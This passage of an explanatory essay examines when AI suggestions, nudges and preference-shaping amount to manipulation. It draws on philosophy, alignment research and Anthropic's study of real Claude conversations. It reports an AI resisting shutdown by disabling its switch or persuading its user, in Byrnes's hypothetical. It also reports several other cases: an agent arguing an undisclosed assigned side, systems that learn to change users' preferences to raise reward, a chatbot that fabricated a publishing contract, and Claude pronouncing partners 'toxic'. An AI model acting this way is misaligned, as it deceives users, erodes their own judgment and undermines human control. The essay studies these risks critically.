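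The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Iago does all of this to Othello. Philosophers call this the trickery account, and it doesn't easily explain manipulation by pressure, since a teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody. Noggle's 2025 version treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and it counts giving in to pressure as a mistake because people who give in act against their own better judgment. Not everyone is convinced that pressure works this way.

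Under the trickery account, whether a suggestion is manipulative also depends on whose norms count. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's definition as centred on the influencer because it depends on what the influencer is trying to do. On this definition, if a vendor ranks surgery first because it sincerely but wrongly believes surgery is best, the ranking is an honest error. Philosophers who use an objective standard could call the same ranking manipulative.

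Klenk himself defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone manipulates a person if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. The test is whether he would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk applies it to a meditation app that sends users reminders. The designers are not manipulating users if they chose the reminders to show them that they have reason to meditate, but they are if they wanted more use of the app no matter what.

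This account covers Mike, who would have used guilt whether or not it taught Janice anything about New York. But it also covers parents who get a small child into the bath with a song, and many sellers. Klenk accepts this and treats manipulation as a morally neutral category that includes some harmless cases. *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because the earlier word suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

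### Five cases

Suppose the software could influence the urologist in any of five ways. Each favours surgery, but she can always choose something else with one click.

1. **Default.** The order form opens with surgery already selected. The vendor does this because doctors then finish the form faster.
2. **Ranked list.** Surgery comes first because it has the highest score, and the vendor honestly believes in the score. The urologist cannot easily find out how it weighs the different outcomes.
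3. **Fear-laden frame.** A red banner reads "Untreated prostate cancer kills". This is true of the disease, but this patient's risk is small. The vendor knows that, and chose the banner because it made more doctors accept surgery.
4. **Disclosed recommendation.** The software recommends surgery, gives its reasons and weights, and adds that surveillance would come first for a patient who cares more about continence.
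5. **Sincere advocacy.** A coin flip assigns the software to surgery. It makes an honest case for surgery, much as the agent did for its assigned side in the Anthropic trial, and mentions neither the coin nor the case for surveillance.

| Case | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes, if inertia decides | Borderline | No | Yes |
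| Ranked list | Partly | Probably | No | Probably not |
| Fear-laden frame | Yes, on a broad reading | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosed recommendation | No | No | No | No |
| Sincere advocacy of a random side | No | Probably | Arguably | No |

The default is a borderline case of hidden influence. The urologist can see that surgery is preselected, just as the cafeteria's customers can see the salad, but she may not notice how this affects her. The default doesn't trick her into a false belief unless she mistakes it for medical advice and the vendor is counting on that. It also gives her no reason to operate. The vendor wanted a faster form and did not care about reasons, so the default is manipulative on Klenk's account, even though its purpose is innocent. That verdict seems harsh, but it identifies the problem with the default, which is that it was chosen for the vendor's convenience and not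 for anything to do with the patient.

The ranked list gives the opposite result. The vendor ranks the treatments to show doctors which one scored best, and a score is some evidence about which to choose. But the urologist cannot see what went into the score, and being listed first influences the choice apart from the score itself.

Of the four accounts, only the hidden influence account doesn't count the banner as manipulation, because a red banner is easy to see and most doctors would recognise an appeal to fear. On the trickery account, the banner is manipulative because the vendor knows it causes more fear than this patient's risk justifies. If the cancer were aggressive, the same banner might cause the right amount of fear, and it would no longer be a trick. Klenk would still object, because the vendor would have used the banner whether or not the cancer was aggressive.

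The accounts disagree most about sincere advocacy, in which the agent argues honestly for a side assigned by coin flip. Klenk asks whether the method reveals reasons, and honest arguments do. His definition does not cover how the influencer came to have the aim, so the coin flip doesn't matter. On Gorin's view the coin flip is decisive, because it deliberately fails to track reasons. On the trickery account, an adviser who knows that both options are defensible but leaves the listener sure of one has given her a belief that falls short by the adviser's own standards, even though each statement is true. A barrister can argue for an assigned side without manipulating the judge, because the judge knows what barristers do. The analysts in the Anthropic trial thought the agent was assisting them, when it was arguing for an assigned side. It is therefore reasonable to call the influence manipulative,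 though the people who assigned the sides and did not disclose this are more plausibly the manipulators than the agent is.

A "yes" in the table does not settle whether the influence is wrong. Susser and colleagues think that manipulation always causes harm, mainly to autonomy, but that a greater benefit can justify it. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so critics need evidence that autonomy was lost. A common intermediate position is that manipulation is usually wrong to some degree, but other considerations can outweigh this. For example, an interrogator may manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, but should prefer an honest method if one would work. Software vendors nearly always have honest methods available.

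### Is choice architecture unavoidable?

Sunstein often replies to critics that choice architecture is unavoidable. Every menu puts some dish first, and every website has a design. Television viewers are more likely to pick channel 2 or 3 than channel 150, even when switching takes almost no effort. In *Nudges Do Not Undermine Human Agency* (2016), he concludes that objecting to nudges as such is as pointless as objecting to contract law as such.

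The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. He takes advantage of the crowding to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this. Similarly, some treatment must come first on the urologist's list, but that does not excuse a vendor who puts surgery first to sell surgical robots.

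Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, also doubts the premise. Researchers have to work hard to find framing effects that are both systematic and large, and some of these effects shrink with experience. People tend to overvalue what they already own, for example, but seasoned traders do so less. Koralus also cites a 2022 reanalysis which found no evidence that nudges work once it corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. If that is right, many choices have several possible frames that lead to much the same decisions, and a designer can simply use one of those. (The Anthropic trial does not contradict this, because its agent offered arguments as well as a frame.)

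Koralus also objects to Sunstein's use of the word "architecture", which Sunstein applies even to a gust of wind or a full moon that affects what people choose. Koralus compares this to calling the uncharted Amazon garden architecture. It would also be odd to cite the many old towns that grew without a planner as proof that urban planning is inevitable.

Sunstein's argument refutes the objection that all steering is wrong, but it does not show that any particular nudge is acceptable. He does not claim that it does, since he rules out nudges that serve illegitimate ends and wants officials to be transparent. The argument is even weaker for AI suggestions, since someone at the vendor chose the weights in the prostate software and could have chosen others.

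### Does disclosure cure manipulation?

If manipulation is hidden influence, telling people about the influence should end it. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design blueprint for AI in virtual and augmented reality, proposes three safeguards, each against a different form of manipulation. It argues that transparency prevents trickery, because users can see what the system is trying to do and how certain it is. It adds that negotiability, the power to decline and override, prevents pressure, and that adaptivity, fitting the support to the user's growing skill, prevents the bypassing of reason.

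Klenk's examples are a problem for the part about transparency. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She has not planned to have children, knows exactly why she is seeing the advertisements and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to make her angry, and they still make her angrier. A notice explaining the method would tell neither woman anything new.

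Klenk also objects on moral and practical grounds. If an influence stops being manipulation once its target sees through it, people who fail to see through it seem partly to blame. Governments may also find it easier to educate the public than to regulate the manipulators. Susser and colleagues can answer part of this, because they distinguish attempted from successful manipulation. A salesman whose customer sees through him has still tried to manipulate her, and we can blame him for that.

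Disclosure probably works best against nudges that relied mainly on being hidden. If the software disclosed to the urologist that a coin flip had assigned it to argue for surgery, she would have good reason to ask for the case for surveillance. But if it disclosed that the vendor chose the red banner because it frightens doctors, she would know why she felt uneasy and might still feel that way. These are thought experiments. How much disclosure weakens a nudge is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from one nudge to another.

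Piumsomboon does not rely on disclosure alone, and Zaire would be better off if she could also turn off the advertisements. The blueprint concedes that choosing what to show users is a value judgment. A vendor could truthfully disclose how accurate its ranking is without disclosing how much weight it gives to continence.

### Hypernudges

The nudges in Thaler and Sunstein's book mostly stay the same for everyone. A cafeteria puts the salad in front of the lasagne and leaves it there. Yeung's *‘Hypernudge’* (2017) introduced the term for nudges that are based on large amounts of data and are "networked, continuously updated, dynamic and pervasive". A hypernudging version of the prostate software would record which rankings the urologist accepts, at what time of day and after how many seconds. It would try small changes in order, wording and timing, keep those that made her accept more often,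 and repeat the process.

Personalisation makes nudges stronger. Suppose that half of all doctors respond to a warning about delay and the other half to a note that most colleagues operate. The right message raises a doctor's acceptance of surgery by 10 percentage points, and the wrong one has no effect. If every doctor gets the same message, acceptance rises by 5 points on average. If the software learns which message works for each doctor and sends that one, acceptance rises by 10 points.

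The data can also show when a person is easiest to influence. Susser and colleagues report that in 2017 an Australian newspaper published internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could. In the hospital, software that maximised acceptance of its rankings might learn to show the most doubtful ones at the end of a long clinic.

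Nobody needs to have intended this. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, as does Noggle (1996), so they would have to say that the software does not manipulate the urologist, or does so only in a looser sense. Klenk's account fits the case better, because a vendor that maximises acceptance without asking why doctors accept is indifferent to their reasons, whatever else it intended. Klenk also doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most of them could not grasp cause and effect. That doubt is less convincing now that language models can explain and compare reasons well. It matters more now whether their developers reward them for doing so or for getting a "yes".

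Personalisation also makes nudges harder to criticise in public. Urologists who all see the same red banner can complain about it together at a conference, but if each sees something different, none of them can tell what the others are responding to. Koralus points out that the only experience people then share may be a general notice that their AI may contain nudges, which would give them about as much control as a cookie banner. Rejecting a hypernudge also differs from ignoring a GPS, because the doctor's refusal supplies data for the next hypernudge.

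### Sunstein's choice engines

The same arithmetic can also be used to benefit people. Sunstein (2024) gives the example of home energy reports, letters meant to help households save money and reduce pollution. Some people would pay not to receive them. Sending the reports only to those who want them and would benefit could therefore do more good than sending them to everyone. Koralus describes a similar problem with warning labels on sugary drinks. The labels have only a small effect on people with poor self-control, whom they should help most, and a stronger effect on people who have no such problem and dislike the labels.

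Sunstein's solution is the choice engine, an AI system that helps consumers choose and that the law may authorise or require. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he argues that such systems could make up for missing information and for biases that lead people to impose costs on their future selves, which economists call internalities. For example, a buyer who looks only at the price of a refrigerator may face higher electricity bills for years. Because people care about different things, he wants a high degree of personalisation and freedom of choice. *Liberal AI* (2026) adds that choice engines can respect dignity as well as autonomy.

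In *Brave new world?* (2025), he also warns that choice engines may have human biases or new ones of their own, that self-interested companies may use them to exploit consumers, and that they may deceive or manipulate. He asks for legal safeguards.

A choice engine that searches for what the buyer says she cares about is very close to a GPS. But Sunstein also suggests that choice engines might take account of externalities, the costs that fall on other people, and might nudge or even require consumers to do so too. There may be good reasons for this, as there are for a tax on pollution, but it is no longer navigability in his sense, because someone other than the buyer has helped to set the destination. Requiring consumers to take account of externalities also goes beyond nudging.

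Others worry less about abuse of the choice engine than about its success, and the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* says its greatest danger is "that it works". Liberals such as Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice partly because the chooser usually knows best, but Sunstein's case for choice engines depends on AI sometimes knowing better. If good advice weakens people's reason to look for themselves, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, few would have a reason to use their right to refuse it, even though everyone would keep that right.

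### AI that asks questions

Koralus objects to central control even when the people in control mean well. He uses pensions as an example. For much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States could count on a pension that required few decisions from them, so accepting what they were given was a sensible habit. Reforms then made that habit costly. Automatic enrolment in a retirement plan repairs some of the damage, but it may also leave people less practised at noticing when conditions change again. Koralus argues that markets and science work well because many people try different things and learn from the results. A central nudge is based on somebody's model of how the world works, and the more people follow it, the less they learn about where that model is wrong. For example, if every hospital's software ranked surgery first, fewer patients would choose surveillance,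 and doctors would learn less about how well it works.

He proposes AI that helps people inquire by asking questions, as Socrates did. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium, in which a person would keep a judgment no matter which of an appropriate range of questions they considered. Suppose someone in a hurry opens a food delivery app and is about to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. He would order the same thing if he thought it over. Then he sees a large banner showing what is most popular in his area today, worries about missing out, and orders that instead. The banner is true and removes no option, so it meets the usual definition of a nudge. But he would not keep his new choice if he considered a few questions about what he wants from dinner.

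Koralus models the AI on a philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the main questions about a topic but does not try to win the student over. The urologist's software might ask whether the patient has anyone to care for, how he would cope with incontinence, and what would have to be true for surveillance to be the better choice. Koralus also wants such systems to be private, under the user's control and open to competition, so that no company or government sets the questions for everyone.

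Koralus acknowledges that questions can steer people too. The tutor's opinion affects which questions come up, and he admits that a sophist can look like a philosopher. Three questions about the dangers of delay would move a urologist towards surgery about as effectively as a red banner. He responds that the system itself must be seeking the truth, but this is hard to check from outside. It helps more that a question leaves the answer to the person, and that users could choose between different sets of questions.

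Socratic dialogue also has practical limits, since a doctor with thirty patients cannot hold one about each of them. Koralus allows for this, because he does not ask people to consider every question and accepts that they need some defaults. His proposal fits a personal assistant better than hospital software, which the urologist neither owns nor chose. As evidence that the goal is realistic, he cites an experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The experiment shows that AI can change minds through dialogue, but a manipulator could use the same ability.

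### Four questions for a nudge

Anne Barnhill has suggested that applied ethics often does not need an agreed definition of manipulation. It is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that bothers people and ask whether that feature is a problem. Four questions cover most of the features that matter for AI suggestions.

1. **Who set the destination?** The patient's priorities should determine what counts as a good treatment. If the vendor's weights do so, the software is not helping him navigate, however accurate it is.
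2. **Can the person see the steering?** The urologist should be able to find out, without much effort, that something favours surgery and why.
3. **Would she endorse it once shown?** This catches influences that work in plain sight, such as the red banner. Few doctors would want a warning that the vendor chose for its effect on them and that exaggerates their patient's risk.
4. **Is refusal cheap?** The cost includes effort and awkward explanations as well as money. In the experiment with emissions data, having to type one number was enough to make people correct fewer errors. People also tend to stay with defaults that they could easily change.

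The disclosed recommendation passes on all four counts if the doctor and patient can change the weights to match the patient's priorities. The ranked list fails on the first two, but the vendor could fix it by showing the weights and letting the doctor and patient change them. The advocate fails on the second. Once the urologist knows about the coin, she might well endorse it, because an honest advocate for each side is useful. The banner can't be fixed in a similar way, so the vendor should remove it.

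Endorsement is the hardest of the four to establish, partly because long exposure to a system may change what people are willing to endorse. It is safer to ask people about a specific design before they start using it. Sunstein discusses a survey in which Hagman and colleagues asked 952 people in Sweden and the United States about specific nudges. More than 80% in both countries accepted letters telling taxpayers that paying is the right thing to do, and about three quarters of the Americans accepted a cafeteria that put healthy food at eye level. But only 42.9% of the Americans accepted a rule that made everyone an organ donor unless they opted out, and only 45.7% accepted a climate fee that airlines would add to the fare unless the traveller declined it. Sunstein's explanation is that people do not want designers to use their inertia against them when a choice is expensive or morally sensitive.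 Prostate surgery is both, so patients will probably object to software that preselects an operation, even if they are happy for it to preselect the date of their next blood test.

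## What if the guidance changes what the person wants?

Asking whether a person would endorse a nudge once she saw it assumes that she already has priorities to judge it by. The man with prostate cancer may not have them yet. He has never lived with incontinence or an untreated tumour, and a month ago he had no reason to compare the two. When the urologist asks what matters most to him, he works out an answer as they talk, and it may depend on which treatment she describes first. Software that lets him set his own weights has the same problem if he copies them from the examples on the screen. Because this kind of advice helps him form his priorities, it makes little sense to judge it by whether it serves priorities he already had.

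### Counsel or manipulation

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), turns this into a general argument in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Researchers often say that AI should empower people and not manipulate them. Both aims refer to what people want, and Byrnes argues that human goals are not fully determined and are open to influence. Suppose someone wants to switch an AI off. The AI could disable the switch or talk him out of wanting to use it. Most people would say that either undermines his control. But if the AI changed his mind by pointing out something important he had missed, many would call that good advice. Byrnes knows of no principled way to distinguish the two kinds of persuasion.

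Byrnes suggests that people decide what counts as manipulation by asking whose free will led to an action. If Bob lies to a colleague about what a button does and the colleague presses it, people say that Bob did it. This works as long as people treat wants as having no causes, but wants do have causes, such as the hormone that an empty stomach releases. The better an observer can predict how someone's wants respond to hormones, circumstances and remarks, the harder it is to say which of them are really the person's own. A very capable AI would be such an observer, so Byrnes doubts that the everyday idea of manipulation would restrain it.

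People also choose the word according to whether they like the result. Those who are good at changing minds tend to call this counsel or inspiration, and Byrnes points to the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. He fears that an AI with a strong aim of its own could likewise shift a society's norms little by little while regarding each step as helpful advice. He has in mind future systems with brain-like motivation and declines to comment on language models, but the difficulty of definition applies to today's chatbots too.

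Several replies to the post try to defend the distinction. One commenter defines deception, without mentioning free will, as A telling H falsehoods and H then acting in a way that serves A's preferences instead of H's own. This definition covers the case of Bob and the button, but it assumes that H's preferences are fixed, so it doesn't help when A tells only truths and H ends up with different preferences.

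Max Harms, another alignment researcher, had proposed a stopgap that penalises the AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that the objection confuses terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental ones, which they want as a means to something else. An AI may tell someone that the shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it may not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about them. Byrnes then added a note that his criticism might be overstated.

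Harms admits that the stopgap would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy. In the clinic, the software could state the risk of incontinence but not play a recording of a former patient describing what it is like. A good urologist might want her patient to hear that recording because it could change how much he minds incontinence.

A further reply is that people can rely on their own judgment even though no sharp line exists. The user tells the AI not to do anything he would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. This is practical and would probably stop crude manipulation. But another commenter, using the example of a fictional AI that wants a world full of pink ponies, objects that the AI can still look for methods the user does not count as manipulation. Someone watching from outside might be appalled by where the conversation led, even though the user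 approved every step.

Byrnes's diagnosis about free will is the more doubtful half of his argument, since many philosophers think a want can have causes and still be one's own. But his conclusion depends only on the other half, that a person's goals are partly unsettled. If they are, an AI can't work out what to do from the instruction "help him get what he wants."

### A model in which preferences change

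Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematics. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward, and let the reward function change. Their version has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind, where each θ stands for whatever affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
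- A, the actions open to the AI;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a turns world state s and mental state θ into s′ and θ′;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in mental state θ assigns to that step.

An action can thus change the person as well as the world, and the same event can earn different rewards under different θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach. They say an AI influences someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

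Suppose an assistant chooses a user's entertainment on four evenings. At first, she values an evening with a film (option A) at 5 and an evening with something new (option B) at 3. One evening of B permanently raises her value for B to 9 and leaves her value for A at 5. If the assistant did nothing, she would watch a film every evening.

The assistant needs a rule for which preferences to count. It could use the ones she had at the start, the ones she has on each evening, or the ones she has at the end:

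| Preferences that count | A every evening | B every evening | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 | A |
| Current | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 30 | B |
| Final | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 36 | B |

In each row, no mixture of A and B scores higher than the better of the two. With current preferences, changing the user's tastes loses the assistant 2 points on the first evening and gains it 4 on each later one, so it raises the total score if there are at least two evenings. With final preferences, it raises the score even if there is only one evening, because the user's new preferences are also used to score the evening that changed them.

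An assistant that goes by her initial preferences has no reason to change what she wants here, but it also ignores changes that have other causes. If a friend taught her to love B, the assistant would keep choosing films. If she had already been hooked on B when she met the assistant, it would choose B every evening, and if she later lost interest, it would draw her back to B. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

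Following a person's initial preferences does not always protect them from change either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant serving this wish encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because the original Derek would have approved.

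Shortening the period that the assistant plans for helps in some cases. If it looked only one evening ahead and counted current preferences, it would choose the film, because 5 is more than 3. But a news app that looks only one step ahead has every reason to use clickbait, which wins a click now and costs the reader's trust later. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for situations with two possible sets of preferences and no way back. If the person's average reward in the long run is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises current preferences will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. The averages in the example are 9 and 5. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time work roughly like this, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. (Training a chatbot on people's approval of its finished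 answers is closer to counting final preferences.)

The example does not say what B is. If B is a gambling app, the assistant has created an addiction, but if B is chamber music, many would say the assistant has educated her. The numbers are the same in both cases, which is why Carroll and colleagues think the formal structure alone may not be enough to determine which preferences should count.

They compare eight objectives. One evaluates each step by the preferences the person would have had without the AI, which in the example again means films. Another, their own proposal, allows only plans that score at least as high as inaction under every possible θ. Under the user's initial preferences, inaction scores 20 and each evening of B takes off 2 points, so the only plan that passes is to leave her alone. That rules out both the gambling app and the chamber music. Each of the eight objectives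 either rewards influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be much use.

The model makes the strong assumptions that people's preferences, and the way they change, are known and that there is a baseline in which the AI does nothing. Such a baseline is hard to imagine for an assistant that someone uses all day. The model's most important omission is that a person in it cannot directly value or reject a change in herself, as real people often do. The user might like to become someone who enjoys chamber music and dread becoming someone who enjoys gambling, although she currently gives both a 3.

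### Which changes are a person's own?

One way to use such attitudes is to ask what the person would want after ideal reflection, with unlimited time and good conditions. Advice would move her towards those wants, and manipulation would move her away from them. This could distinguish the music from the gambling, but Byrnes asks whether the result of endless reflection is well defined, and what to do if the person would go mad in the process. One commenter believes that people have contradictory desires, which may not become coherent however long they think.

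Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they changed is much easier, but this test fails in the cases that matter most. Byrnes observes that a successfully brainwashed person is by definition happy about it, so the judgment has to come beforehand. A proposal that one commenter attributes to ARC Theory, an alignment research group, is meant to fix the test by polling many possible future selves, including those who would exist if the AI had acted differently. Suppose the assistant could have introduced the user to any of twenty things, and only one of the resulting selves would be addicted to gambling. The others could outvote her, but they could also outvote a self who had come to love music, unless they could see that her life had gone well. The commenter acknowledges that the result depends on how one weights the selves.

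Consent in advance is a more familiar safeguard, since people agree to therapy and coaching in order to change. One commenter would probably let an AI make them enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want it to ask first. The main objection is that people have to predict how the change will go when they consent. Clients who consented sometimes conclude later that their therapist or coach manipulated them.

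Some changes are also hard to predict even in principle. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard. Paul argues that some experiences change what a person values in ways she cannot evaluate beforehand. Callard describes aspiration, in which someone works towards a value she does not yet fully understand. A student who takes up chamber music to learn to love it is aspiring in this sense, so she cannot give fully informed consent to the result. The patient choosing between surgery and surveillance is in a similar position, although he did not seek it out.

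Ji also borrows a distinction from Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she faces a life-changing, often irreversible choice as her own. She converts when someone forces a new outlook on her, and drifts when circumstances carry her into a new life. The distinction depends on how she entered that life, whichever way it may turn out. Ji worries that AI makes drifting look like opting, because a ranked list of careers can make one future seem realistic and responsible before the person has asked whether she wants it. In an extreme case that Ji cites, a chatbot spent months praising poems that a security guard in Guangdong wrote in his spare time. It then invented a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet the agent, but nobody came. The chatbot clearly deceived him, but it had also helped to shape what he hoped to become. Ji offers a philosophical argument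 with illustrations, and doesn't measure how often AI influences people in these ways.

Another approach looks at the process of change. It builds on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which in its usual form says that

P_now(X | P_later(X) = p) = p.

If a person learned that she would later be 80% sure of something, she should be 80% sure of it now. This principle is sensible if she will become sure by reading the evidence, but not if she will be sure because she is drunk or because someone has made her doubt her own memory. A commenter on Byrnes's post extends the idea to preferences, and calls a process of change legitimate if people now defer to the opinions it will give them. Many people refuse heroin although they expect they would enjoy it and want more, so for them heroin is not a legitimate way to acquire a desire. Someone who expects to love chamber music after a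 month of concerts may well take that as a reason to go, which would make the concerts legitimate by the same test.

This fits ordinary judgments better than any of the eight objectives, and it doesn't require anyone to know the outcome of infinite reflection. But the commenter concedes that the word "legitimate" only labels the distinction and doesn't explain it. People's views about which processes to trust can also be influenced. A user who has spent a year with a persuasive assistant may think long talks with it are the best way to form an opinion. Buijsman and colleagues' minimum condition for authentic change is that the person could in principle become aware of the change. This gives some protection here because the condition doesn't depend on her approval.

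One could instead restrict the AI's aims, so that it gives people relevant information without trying to make them want anything in particular. Byrnes thinks this matches common intuitions well, but rejects it because he wants AI to explain difficult and unwelcome truths. A good explainer cares whether the listener has understood, and understanding changes what people want. A commenter answers that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully without favouring any particular conclusion. That seems a reasonable rule for the urologist's software, which could check that the patient has understood the risks without trying to influence how much he minds them. The rule would not prevent side effects, since a system that maximises clicks can change its users' tastes even when changing them is not one of its goals.

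A commenter suggests a test that avoids most of these questions: check whether the outcome depends on who is listening. An adviser that wants everyone to choose pink ponies will adapt its arguments to each person but lead them all to ponies, whereas good advice leads people with different values to different choices. In the Anthropic trial, the analysts' choices depended mostly on a coin flip, so by this test the agent was more like the pony adviser than a good one. The test isn't conclusive, because good advice can also lead everyone to the same answer. For example, nearly every smoker should be advised to stop. But a researcher can apply the test without first deciding what anyone's true values are, by varying the adviser's aim and the listeners' values separately.

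### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. They define values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, so a new taste in evening entertainment would not count.

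The paper illustrates the three parts with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, which would distort her picture of reality. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, contrary to her own values, which would distort her value judgment. Or it might write a public comment in her name that misstates her position, which would distort her action.

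Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone's authentic values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make distortion possible. For value judgments, they looked for users handing moral questions to the AI. This counts as moderate if a user asks Claude whether she is a good person, and severe if she says she trusts only its ethical guidance. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

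Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

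The severe rates are so low that small rating errors matter. If the classifier wrongly labeled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would account for the whole figure for value judgments. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that check is too coarse to rule out such errors. The initial filter also missed a little over 10% of the relevant conversations, which would make the measured rates too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise.

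The pattern of behaviour is probably more reliable than the rates. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, nearly all users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few argued with the answer. Claude labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what the users wanted from a relationship. Anthropic stresses that Claude was not pushing these users in a direction of its own, and that they gave up their judgment voluntarily. Manipulation, in most senses, is therefore a poor description, but the resulting judgments may still be inauthentic. A person who asks for a verdict while her priorities are unsettled may be especially likely to adopt the one she gets.

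Sharma and colleagues also looked for actualised disempowerment, meaning signs in the conversation that a distortion had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgments.

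That zero is weak evidence that people's values stayed the same. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not compare what anyone valued before and after months of use. They counted a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same chat. Someone whose values had changed completely would have nothing to regret, just as Byrnes's brainwashed person has no complaint. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may lose themselves gradually, as some do in a relationship, and that single instances could add up over time. Their data neither support this hypothesis nor count against it. To test it, researchers would have to ask people about their values, randomly assign them to different kinds of AI advice and ask again months later.

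User ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which people had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. These users chose to give feedback, so they may not be typical. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three types of distortion. The share was below average when there were signs that a distorted value judgment or action had actually occurred. The classifier counted expressions of regret among those signs, which partly explains the drop. Users who had apparently come to believe something false, and in some cases acted on it, still gave a larger share of thumbs up than average.

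## How can options be presented so that the person still decides?

People sometimes give above-average ratings to conversations that misled them, so designers cannot use ratings to determine which way of presenting options leaves users in charge. Experiments that compare versions of the same interface are a better guide. A hospital redesigning the urologist's screen would have to decide when to show the ranking, whether to present the case for one treatment or for each, whether to ask about the patient's aims, what to explain, and which clicks should take extra effort.

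### Before or after the person's own view

The software can show its suggestion at once or hold it back until the urologist has recorded her own view. Holding it back is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people think before they take advice. The method comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt snap judgments.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals and the second highest in carbohydrates in the rest. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise,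 had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but people without any AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain in accuracy on those meals should have added almost 5 points overall. The smaller rise suggests that forcing also led people to reject some correct suggestions.

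The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people tended to do worse on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system more. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking got both the ingredient and its best replacement right in 2% of cases without forcing and 11% with it. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

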